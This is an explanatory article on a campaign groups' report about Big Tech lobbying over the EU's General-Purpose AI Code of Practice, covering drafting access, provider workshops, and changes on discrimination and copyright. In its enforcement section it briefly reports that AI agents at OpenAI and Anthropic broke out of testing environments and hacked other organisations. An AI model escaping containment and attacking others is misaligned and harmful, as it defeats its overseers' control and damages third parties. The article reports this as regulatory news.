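# The Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl report on Big Tech's influence over the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

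## The Code, the two organisations and what they reported

*Coded for Privileged Access* is an investigation of lobbying over the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how AI companies can comply with part of the European Union's AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group in Brussels, published it with LobbyControl, a German group, on 30 April 2025. The two groups contend that large technology companies, most of them American, had better access than other participants to the people drafting the Code, and that the companies used this access to weaken the Code's provisions on safety and copyright. Quotations below follow the full text cross-posted on the website Brave New Europe.

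### What the AI Act requires of model providers

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are examples. The legal definition depends on whether a model "displays significant generality", which is hard to measure, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, uses a rule of thumb. Its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* counts a model as GPAI if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

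The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by its use. It would have banned some applications, put strict rules on risky ones and left most of the rest alone. A model with no fixed use fits badly into this scheme. Lawmakers added separate rules for these models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), an essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, says they did so "hastily".

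Article 53 of the Act applies to every model provider, meaning a company that develops a GPAI model and places it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider must keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and obeying rights reservations. These are notices, often machine-readable, in which copyright holders forbid text and data mining of their works. Finally, the provider must publish a summary of the content it used to train the model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

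Article 55 covers systemic risk and applies only to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the first threshold, though the Commission is reviewing that figure. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* prints beside the article, includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", but only where the risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models. People can cite the range of harms to argue that discrimination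 belongs on the list of systemic risks, or the restriction to argue that it doesn't.

### Why the detail went into a voluntary Code

Article 55 does not list the risks a provider must look for. It calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but names none. EU product law usually fills such gaps with a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Such standards take years, and the Act provides for codes of practice in the meantime. *Article 56*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees GPAI models, responsible for getting a code written. A code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the types of systemic risk and the procedures for assessing and managing them. The Code's drafters therefore had to decide much of what the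 law would mean in practice.

Corporate Europe Observatory gives a more political explanation. It says that a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023 between the European Parliament, the Commission and the member states severely weakened most of the binding obligations on general-purpose AI, and left important safeguards on fundamental rights and copyright to a voluntary code. Both explanations can be true. The Act treats the Code as a stopgap until standards are in place, and companies may well find a stopgap easier to accept if they can help shape it.

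Signing the Code creates no new legal duties. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes it in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* as guidance on obligations that providers already have. Signatories gain an easier way to prove compliance, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises them less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods would bring. Of the Code's three chapters, Transparency and Copyright correspond to Article 53 and concern all providers, while Safety and Security corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few with the most advanced models.

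A company that does not sign the Code is still bound by both articles. It has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must demonstrate its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. The Act allows a provider that follows the Code to rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard brings a "presumption of conformity". Under that presumption, regulators treat a provider that follows the standard as compliant until there is evidence to the contrary.

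The Commission had some leverage of its own. Article 56 allows it to approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union", and it could have written common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025. A boycott by the companies would therefore not have freed them from regulation, but it would have embarrassed the Commission. A civil society participant told the two campaign groups that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources".

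### The drafting process

The AI Office organised the work and appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs (all called "chairs" here) to write the text. About 1,000 participants could give them feedback, according to the Euronews story *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). The participants, together called the plenary, were divided into four working groups led by the chairs. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) also describes this arrangement. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic risk: how to identify and assess it, how to reduce it by technical means, and how providers should manage it internally.

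Corporate Europe Observatory writes that more than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest in the process. That figure counts people, and the group puts the number of organisations at nearly 400. Model providers had separate workshops with the chairs, and a consortium of outside consultants assisted the AI Office. The campaign groups object to both arrangements.

Drafting went in rounds. The chairs issued a draft, participants commented on it in meetings and in writing, and the chairs revised.

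| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office opens its call for participants |
| 30 September 2024 | Kick-off plenary |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| March 2025 | Third draft |
| 30 April 2025 | Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl publish their report |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The obligations on GPAI models begin to apply |
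| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |

The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. The AI Office missed it, saying it wanted longer feedback cycles "as requested by all stakeholders". STM, an association of academic publishers, was itself lobbying for stronger copyright terms. Its *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* reports that technology companies and rightsholders were both unhappy with the third draft. The campaign groups' report came out during this delay, ten weeks before the final text. It assesses the third draft, not the Code that companies later signed.

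### Enforcement by the end of 2026

The obligations carried no sanctions for the first year. The Commission could investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it.

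On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the Code has become the standard even for companies that refused to sign it, and a weak passage in it lowers that standard for everyone.

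The first serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research activities and both breaches happened during testing.

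### The two organisations

Both organisations are campaign groups and do not claim to be neutral. A later Euronews story, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), calls them "non-profit campaign groups". In an earlier report on the AI Act, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), Corporate Europe Observatory describes itself as "a research and campaign group" that works with social movements "to develop alternatives to the dominance of corporate power". In *Coded for Privileged Access*, the groups write that "Big Tech", their term for the largest US technology companies, "cannot be seen as just another stakeholder", and they urge the Commission to stand firm against the industry's agenda. They also disclose a small stake in the copyright question, because at least two of Corporate Europe Observatory's books are in LibGen, a database of pirated books that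 Meta used to train one of its models.

The report on the Code followed earlier studies of lobbying over the AI Act. Schyns's study, from February 2023, used documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory to argue that technology companies had lobbied successfully for weaker safety obligations in the Act. The group's *Byte by byte* (2023), published in November, concluded that privileged access had let the companies largely prevent requirements for foundation models, an older term for roughly what are now called GPAI models. The December negotiation then added obligations for such models to the Act, though the group considered them badly diluted. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory examined the role of large companies in the committees that write the technical standards for the AI Act. The two organisations have continued this kind of work since the report on the Code. For LobbyControl's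 *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, they compared a later set of Commission proposals, the Digital Omnibus, with the lobbying positions of technology companies and their associations.

### What they reported

*Coded for Privileged Access* argues that Big Tech "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process" and "successfully lobbied for a much weaker Code than could have been". The groups drew on interviews with insiders and on lobby papers, the documents in which companies or associations tell officials what changes they want in a rule. The named interviewees include Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression organisation Article 19 and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who wrote the newsletter above. Two more interviewees came from the European Writers' Council, an authors' federation, which confirmed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice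 procedures* (2025) that they took part. Others spoke anonymously, including someone at a non-profit that works on AI governance. None of the named interviewees came from a model provider or the AI Office, and the companies' views come mostly from their papers. These include confidential papers that Google and Microsoft sent to member states, one by Meta, and a submission by the employers' federation BusinessEurope to a Swedish ministry. The groups present three lines of evidence. First, insiders say that model providers met the chairs in separate workshops, while other participants had to submit questions in advance and react with emojis. Second, the lobby papers and successive drafts show that companies asked for changes on discrimination and copyright, and that the third draft then moved in their direction. Third, the three consultancies that supported the AI Office, Wavestone, Intellera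 and the Centre for European Policy Studies, had business ties to the companies that the Code addresses.

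## What insiders and official records show about access to the drafters

The chairs met model providers in separate provider workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 15 US companies on a reported list of invitees, nearly half of the total. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, along with European developers such as Mistral AI and SiloAI. The about 350 other organisations in the drafting process, including rights groups, small businesses and academics, had no access to these workshops.

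The number of US companies is by itself weak evidence of unequal access. Under the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), any provider with existing or planned operations in the EU could take part, and many of the largest developers are American. An invitation also doesn't show that a company attended or what it said. What people could do in each kind of meeting is a better measure.

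### Working groups and workshops

Working group members submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted the chairs to answer. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, participants had no chat function and could not unmute themselves. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 said that during other people's comments "the only option is reacting through emojis".

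Some participants did speak, however. In its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the European Commission wrote that working group members could give "verbal feedback" and answer the chairs' questions in polls. *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, published on the legal website MediaLaws, reports that members could ask to speak, but each meeting had room for only ten speakers, chosen in advance. Each working group had about 300 members, so about one in thirty could speak at a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory complains that the deadline for requesting a speaking slot fell before participants had seen the document under discussion.

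An online meeting of 300 people needs rules of this kind, but the provider workshops were much smaller and could work as conversations. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs were to lead the discussion with guiding questions, some based on what the companies had written in an earlier consultation. The Commission called the workshops "crucial" because providers could talk to the chairs directly.

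Providers also had one more round of meetings than everyone else. The dates below come from the European Commission's notices and its process page, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as it stood in late March 2025.

| Stage | All participants | Model providers only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | Kick-off plenary, 30 September 2024 | First workshop, 23 October 2024 |
| On the first draft | Working groups, week of 18 November | Second round, November or December |
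| On the second draft | Working groups, week of 13 January 2025 | Third round, week of 20 January |
| On the third draft | Working groups, week of 17 March | Fourth round, week of 24 March |

The October workshop took place three weeks before the first draft appeared. By then, other participants had only answered a written consultation and attended the kick-off plenary. This supports the campaign groups' claim that the companies had an advantage "from early on". In January and March, the companies met the chairs a week after the working groups did, so they could respond to objections others had raised in those meetings.

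Everyone could comment in writing, and the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft. The European Writers' Council complained to Commissioner Virkkunen of a "rushed procedure". The AI Office had promised two weeks for written comments. It allowed nearly four weeks for the second draft, though these ran over Christmas, and 19 days for the third. The third draft came about three weeks later than the Commission had announced and, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, arrived without notice. Many civil society organisations had only one or two people following the whole process, so an unannounced deadline was harder for them to meet than for a company with a large policy team.

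Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop. The Commission first mentioned one on 11 March 2025, when it wrote in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on GPAI models. Van der Geest confirmed that one took place and said the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible. MediaLaws says civil society never had a workshop, but van der Geest is the better witness because her organisation was actively involved in the discussions. The prediction of minor changes proved too pessimistic. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* that by June a revised draft had broadened the risk categories to include fundamental rights and democratic processes.

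### What the witnesses could know

Van der Geest and Nicole Pfister Fetz, the secretary general of the European Writers' Council, were describing a process in which their own organisations took part, and their accounts agree with the Commission's notices on the main points. Pfister Fetz also said, in a detail missing from the notices, that she asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Participants voted on which questions the chairs would answer, and the lack of a list made it harder for allied groups to find one another and vote together.

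Both women represent organisations that wanted a stronger Code and were not in the provider workshops. They can show that they had less contact with the chairs than the companies had, but not what the companies said in the workshops or that a chair changed a particular passage because of it. The anonymous sources are harder to assess. One said that civil society organisations "felt drowned out", which is a fair report of an impression. Others said that the AI Office sometimes side-stepped controversial questions, but the published account gives no example that anyone could check.

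Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain took a milder view, telling the campaign groups that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise". The AI Office had included civil society, which the AI Act did not require, and had also given model providers direct access.

There was also contact outside the official meetings, and a public record of it exists for one chair, Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the working group on copyright. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* includes nine online meetings with eight technology companies: two with OpenAI, and one each with Adobe, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Midjourney, Hugging Face and Alibaba. He had five with rightsholders, including the picture agency Getty Images, the German news agency dpa and the publishers' association STM. He also met Open Future, an NGO that works on copyright and digital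 policy. Two further entries name no organisation. The list covers only one of the 13 chairs, and the companies faced their best-organised opponents on copyright.

### The replies of the Commission and Google

The Commission did not answer the campaign groups before they published. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier later told Euronews that "no one received any 'structural favouring'", as Kroet reported. He added that all participants had an equal chance to contribute "through the same channels".

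The Commission's own evidence shows that the second statement is wrong. In July 2024 the AI Office announced that providers would attend dedicated workshops with the chairs "in addition to their Plenary participation". Regnier may have meant that everyone could use the plenary, the working groups and the written consultations. That is true, but providers also had the workshops. His denial of favouritism is harder to refute, because officials can have a good reason to meet one group more often. The AI Office's reason was that providers were the "main addressees" of the Code and would have to apply it.

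Google, by contrast, complained at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Corporate Europe Observatory replied that only a superficial reading could support this. Google was right about the numbers, since the invited providers made up less than a tenth of the nearly 400 organisations. But the rest had differing interests. According to EPD, a network of organisations that support democracy, nearly half of the participants came from industry and only 11 percent from civil society. Some of those companies build products on other firms' models and may well want more information from developers than developers wish to give, so not all of industry was on Google's side.

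Headcounts are a poor guide to influence because the plenary never voted on the text. A company did not need a majority if it could explain a technical objection to the chairs in a small meeting.

### What the AI Act allowed

Article 56(3) of the Act, the legal basis for the workshops, allows the AI Office to invite "all providers of general-purpose AI models" and national authorities to "participate in the drawing-up" of codes. Civil society organisations, industry, academia and others "may support the process". The paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets this as a leading role for providers and a "more limited, supportive role" for everyone else. On that interpretation, the AI Office gave civil society more than the law required, as Farrell said.

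Article 56 only partly favours the companies. It permits the AI Office to invite all providers, which gives no support to selecting a few, and it does not mention private meetings. Article 56(4) also says that the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, "shall aim to ensure" that codes take "due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties", including the people affected. This duty concerns the content of the Code, and the AI Office could in principle meet it without giving every group the same number of meetings. MediaLaws quotes Article 56 as requiring the "involvement of all interested parties", but those words are not in the article.

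Access was therefore unequal, and the law allowed at least some of that inequality. The campaign groups' word "privileged" suggests that the access was also undue. A reasonable test is whether the companies could influence the text in ways that other participants could neither see nor answer. Separate workshops would be acceptable by that test if the AI Office told everyone else what the companies had said, as it had promised to do.

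In its July 2024 call, the European AI Office promised to keep the workshops transparent, for example by sharing minutes with everyone in the plenary. In October the Commission promised "high-level" minutes of the workshops, which would follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. In December the Commission reported that officials had taken minutes and would share them. By late March 2025 its process page no longer mentioned minutes and said only that the AI Office was "ensuring transparency into these discussions". Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants had never received any minutes.

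Regnier's quoted reply did not address this point. If the sources are right, the AI Office broke a promise it had made three times, and so removed the safeguard that made separate workshops defensible. High-level minutes without names would not have revealed which company asked for what, but they would have given other participants something to respond to. When work began in November 2025 on another code, about labelling AI-generated content, the Commission did publish minutes and a participant list, along with its report on the first meetings, *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025).

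### From the third draft to the final Code

Written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, and the chairs then worked on the final text out of public view. Kroet (2025) reports in *US tech giants ask European Commission for 'simplest possible' AI code* that representatives of Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI met Werner Stengg, an official in Virkkunen's cabinet (her team of political advisers), in May. They asked for a Code that was "as simple as possible", stayed within the scope of the AI Act and gave signatories enough time to implement it. This was ordinary lobbying, and the Commission published the minutes, but it shows that six large companies could put their case to the commissioner's own staff almost two months after the formal deadline. STM also had late contact, meeting Peukert on 21 May to discuss the third draft.

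On 30 June Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati made a more serious allegation, writing that a small number of leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Nemitz had retired that year as a principal adviser at the Commission, and Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Both know the institutions well, but they did not say which companies had seen the draft or how they knew.

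Other accounts support part of the allegation. Bertuzzi, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported on 24 June that developers of general-purpose models had received a revised draft, but he did not limit this to US companies. In July a group of members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act complained to the Commission that it had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes, while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The word "reportedly" suggests that the members were relying on what others had told them. The three accounts make it likely that providers saw a late draft that other participants did not, but they do not show that only US companies saw it.

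This is the best evidence of undue access, and it dates from after the campaign groups' report. Participants cannot respond to companies' comments on a text they have not seen, and by June there was no further round of comments. But others also had influence at this stage. Brando Benifei, one of the members who complained, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft, although providers had also "obtained important concessions".

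On 25 June more than 40 academics and organisations, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, sent an open letter to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission. According to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, they urged her to resist lobbying against the Code. They also demanded mandatory testing by outside experts for models that pose systemic risks, a procedure for updating the Code, including in emergencies, and more staff for the AI Office, with 100 people in its safety unit. Catelijne Muller signed as president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, whose *Open Letter* warned that lobbyists were "making a final push" to dilute or derail the Code. The letter to von der Leyen shows how worried the signatories were, but it contains no information about who had met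 the chairs. Some signatories had taken part in the process themselves, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which was a plenary participant according to its *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*.

The last provider workshop was on 2 July, eight days before the Commission published the Code. *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission invited companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to see the final version. *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign* (Kroet, 2025) cites an internal document that put the "benefits of signing the Code" on the agenda. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) lists a joint closing event for the following day. By then the Commission was trying to persuade companies to sign a finished text, so this workshop is weaker evidence of influence over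 the drafting than the circulation of a revised draft in June.

### The documents released to Mateus Carvalho

In December 2025 Mateus Carvalho, a researcher studying public participation in EU policymaking, used the EU's access-to-documents rules to ask the Commission for records showing which civil society organisations had taken part in drafting the Code and what they had contributed. In February 2026 the Commission described the kinds of documents it held and asked him to choose 15. Carvalho objected that this was too few for serious research. He wrote that if the Commission had to cut back on the lists of participants, he would settle for the minutes of the workshops.

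Documents held by the Commission help to check several earlier claims. They include a list of all participants, the kind of document that Pfister Fetz had requested without success. The Commission also holds about 354 general feedback forms on the first draft, the same number it gave in December 2024, but only 229 on the second and 158 on the third. Part of the drop may be due to a separate form for the working group on risk assessment, which the Commission introduced with the second draft. The drop also fits the complaint that small organisations could not keep up, and at least one, Reporters Without Borders, walked out. However, the totals do not show who stopped commenting.

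Carvalho's narrowed request referred to five sets of workshop minutes. That would match the four rounds of provider workshops up to March 2025 plus the one in July, although neither he nor the Commission specified which workshops the minutes covered. The Commission later sent him three replies with a total of 17 attachments. Its covering messages do not describe the files, so the correspondence is evidence that officials kept minutes but does not show what the companies told the chairs. It is also consistent with what the campaign groups' sources said, because the AI Office could have taken minutes without ever sending them to the participants.

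## What comparing lobby papers with the drafts shows

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl looked for changes that companies had requested in lobby papers, then checked whether the chairs made them in the next draft. They mainly compared papers about the second draft (December 2024) with the third draft (March 2025). They used the same method in their January 2026 study of the Digital Omnibus.

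A match between a lobby paper and a draft is good evidence that the company got what it wanted, but weaker evidence that lobbying was the reason, because the drafters may have had others. The drafts are public, so anyone can check them. The papers by Google and Microsoft are confidential, and readers depend on the excerpts that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl chose to publish.

### Discrimination

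In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs divided the Code's list of risks into two levels. Signatories had to treat five "selected systemic risks" as systemic in every case: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; loss of human oversight; and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". They only had to consider the others, which included privacy infringements and child sexual abuse material. The chairs gave the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions as an example of the discrimination risk, and they excluded intentional misuse.

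Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their papers to member states to ask for discrimination to be put on the list of optional risks. The chairs made the change in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025). The draft kept four selected risks and made "risk to non-discrimination" an example of "other types of risks for potential consideration". Providers now had to assess discrimination only if "it can be reasonably foreseen" that the model would pose this risk and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory, referring to the first condition, "It will be left up to the model providers to decide."

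The change also affected how providers had to assess the risks they identified. For the four selected risks, the third draft required measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the provider would treat as unacceptable. The tiers were optional for all other risks, so a company that found a systemic risk of discrimination would still have needed some criteria for accepting or rejecting it, but not a measurable limit.

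The chairs partly reversed course in the final Code, but Google and Microsoft kept most of what they had asked for. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to list risks that could be systemic. They must draw on five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. They then analyse the risks on their list and decide which ones are systemic. Discrimination did not return to the shorter list of risks that every signatory must treat as systemic, which has the same four entries as in the third draft. A provider can therefore no longer ignore discrimination, but it can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind.

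### Copyright

BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter. Someone at an AI governance non-profit told the campaign groups that the industry had also resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

In the table, "robots.txt" refers to a file that website owners use to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, which pages to leave alone. "Overfitting" means that a model has fitted its training data so closely that it may reproduce parts of it.

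| Subject | Second draft | Objection quoted by the campaign groups | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | "Copyright due diligence", with "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to obtain assurances about copyright and lawful access, and to check their plausibility | Google and Microsoft: this would "reverse the burden of proof" | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether the crawlers that collected the data obeyed robots.txt | No measure |
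| Copyright-infringing output | "Best efforts" to prevent overfitting; providers must prohibit infringing uses of the model | None | "Reasonable efforts" to limit memorisation that leads to repeated infringement; prohibition kept, except for open-source models | "Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against reproducing training content; prohibition kept |

The entries for the final Code are based on three summaries of its copyright chapter: Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025), Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*, and a 2025 analysis by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain. The two law firms list five measures, none of which covers datasets from third parties.

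On these datasets, the campaign groups understate what the companies gained. They stress that due diligence became "reasonable efforts", but under the second draft providers already had to make only reasonable and proportionate efforts. The bigger change was in what a provider had to find out. Under the second draft, it had to ask about the data's copyright status, lawful access and compliance with the legal exceptions for data mining, and examine random samples if the assurances were insufficient. Under the third draft, it had to ask only whether crawlers had obeyed robots.txt, which would not reveal whether a book came from a pirate library. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the NGO Open Future concluded that the third draft left the downloading of pirated books outside the Code. The chairs dropped the measure from the final text.

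The groups overstate their case on infringing output. They write that a prohibition on "copyright infringing uses of the model" turned into reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. These were separate measures in the second draft, and the chairs merged them in the third. The chairs kept the prohibition but added an exception for open-source models. They weakened the other measure from best to reasonable efforts and limited it to models that infringe "repeatedly". The final wording requires technical safeguards and looks stricter than the third draft. The groups also quote no company that had objected to either measure, so they don't show that these changes matched a lobbying demand.

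COMMUNIA reports that a chair gave the plenary a legal reason for reconsidering the measure on memorisation, namely that "memorisation" is a technical term with no legal definition. Drafters can have such a reason without being lobbied.

The groups' broader claim, that "obligations changed to encouragements", is correct in places. The second draft required signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, but in the third the chairs only encouraged them to. However, Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* concludes that most of the core content remained.

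### Other explanations for the changes

The identical wording shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association, but not that the chairs acted on the request. The companies sent these papers to member states, while the chairs wrote the drafts. The request could have reached the chairs through their meetings with member state representatives on the AI Board, or through a provider workshop, but the campaign groups do not show that it did.

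In the third draft, the chairs explained that some of the risks they had removed were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including EU law on data protection and online platforms. This is a reasonable argument, since whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends partly on how an employer uses it, and the Act has separate rules for AI systems in recruitment. However, those laws already existed in December, when the same chairs put discrimination on the mandatory list, so their existence alone doesn't explain why the chairs changed their minds within three months.

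Feedback on the second draft is the most likely cause, since the chairs credited it with "substantial changes". They counted 336 written submissions, probably including the separate forms on risk assessment. Many others commented besides companies, and the companies did not all want the same thing. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face objects to the four remaining selected risks and argues for a focus on more immediate concerns.

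The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, tried without success to change the same passage. It wanted the first draft's definition of discrimination broadened. CDT (2024) objected to the words "large-scale", because providers might then neglect small minorities, and "illegal", because it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applied to these models. The chairs kept both words in the second draft. In the next round, the companies asked for the whole category to become optional, and it became optional. One comparison of this kind cannot establish a pattern, but it supports the campaign groups' account better than the identical wording does.

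Politics had also moved in the companies' direction. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, describes how EU policy turned towards cutting red tape and closing the innovation gap with competitors, and concludes that the Code "faces a challenging political situation". In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google criticised the Code, Commissioner Virkkunen promised at a summit in Paris that it would not create "any extra burden". If the Commission already wanted lighter rules, it would have needed little persuading. But the deregulatory turn is only partly a rival explanation to lobbying, because the companies encouraged it and framed their demands to suit it.

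The US government also put pressure on the EU. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that EU regulation could "kill" AI, and in the same month the Trump administration threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined US technology companies. Euronews (2025) noted that the US Mission to the EU then sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome in the letter and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The letter was reported about six weeks after the third draft, so it is unlikely to have caused the changes in that draft. It could have influenced the final draft, but the chairs strengthened that draft's passage on fundamental rights.

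That later change shows why a match between a lobby paper and a draft isn't enough to prove influence. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament had written to Virkkunen of their "great concern" about the loophole in the third draft, and the final Code then narrowed it. If a match were proof, this one would prove that the eight politicians had influence too.

### What the companies asked for and did not get

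The campaign groups present demands that succeeded, but judging the industry's influence also requires looking at demands that failed. Two unsigned papers in the German parliament's lobby register are useful for this because they list many requests. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* covers the second draft, and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* covers the third. Both favour model providers.

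| Demand or objection | Next version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *On the second draft* | *Third draft* | |
| Performance indicators set "perverse incentives" | The chairs removed all of them | Met |
| Reports every six months take staff from their main work | Flexible triggers replaced the six-monthly re-evaluation of models | Largely met |
| Risk assessment by third parties should not be mandatory | Still mandatory, with exceptions and a grace period until November 2025 | Mostly refused |
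| Disclosure of energy use is disproportionate | The documentation form still had a section on energy | Refused |
| *On the third draft* | *Final Code* | |
| Harmful manipulation should become an optional risk | Still one of the four mandatory risks | Refused |
| External assessment should be voluntary | Still mandatory, with two exceptions | Mostly refused |
| No prescribed qualifications for evaluation teams | Qualifications such as a PhD became "indicative" | Partly met |
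| No separate assessment of adequacy for each model | Adequacy became part of the review of a provider's safety framework | Largely met |

The request on harmful manipulation is the most useful comparison with the discrimination example. Its unnamed author argued that this risk depends on how companies deploy a model, that providers cannot easily measure it in the model itself, and that another part of the Act already covers it. The chairs had given a similar reason for demoting discrimination, but they did not agree to this request, so they evidently did not remove every risk that the industry wanted removed.

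External assessment was another important, though partial, defeat for the industry. Under the final Code, a provider must have qualified independent evaluators test its model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception addresses the lobby paper's complaint that few such evaluators exist.

Some of the successes are also ambiguous. The chairs wrote that they had removed certain performance indicators because these were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a provider could reach the target without making its model safer. The lobby paper makes nearly the same point. The industry may have persuaded the chairs, or it may have been right about a badly designed rule. Two papers are a small sample, and one concession on copyright may matter more to a company than several on paperwork.

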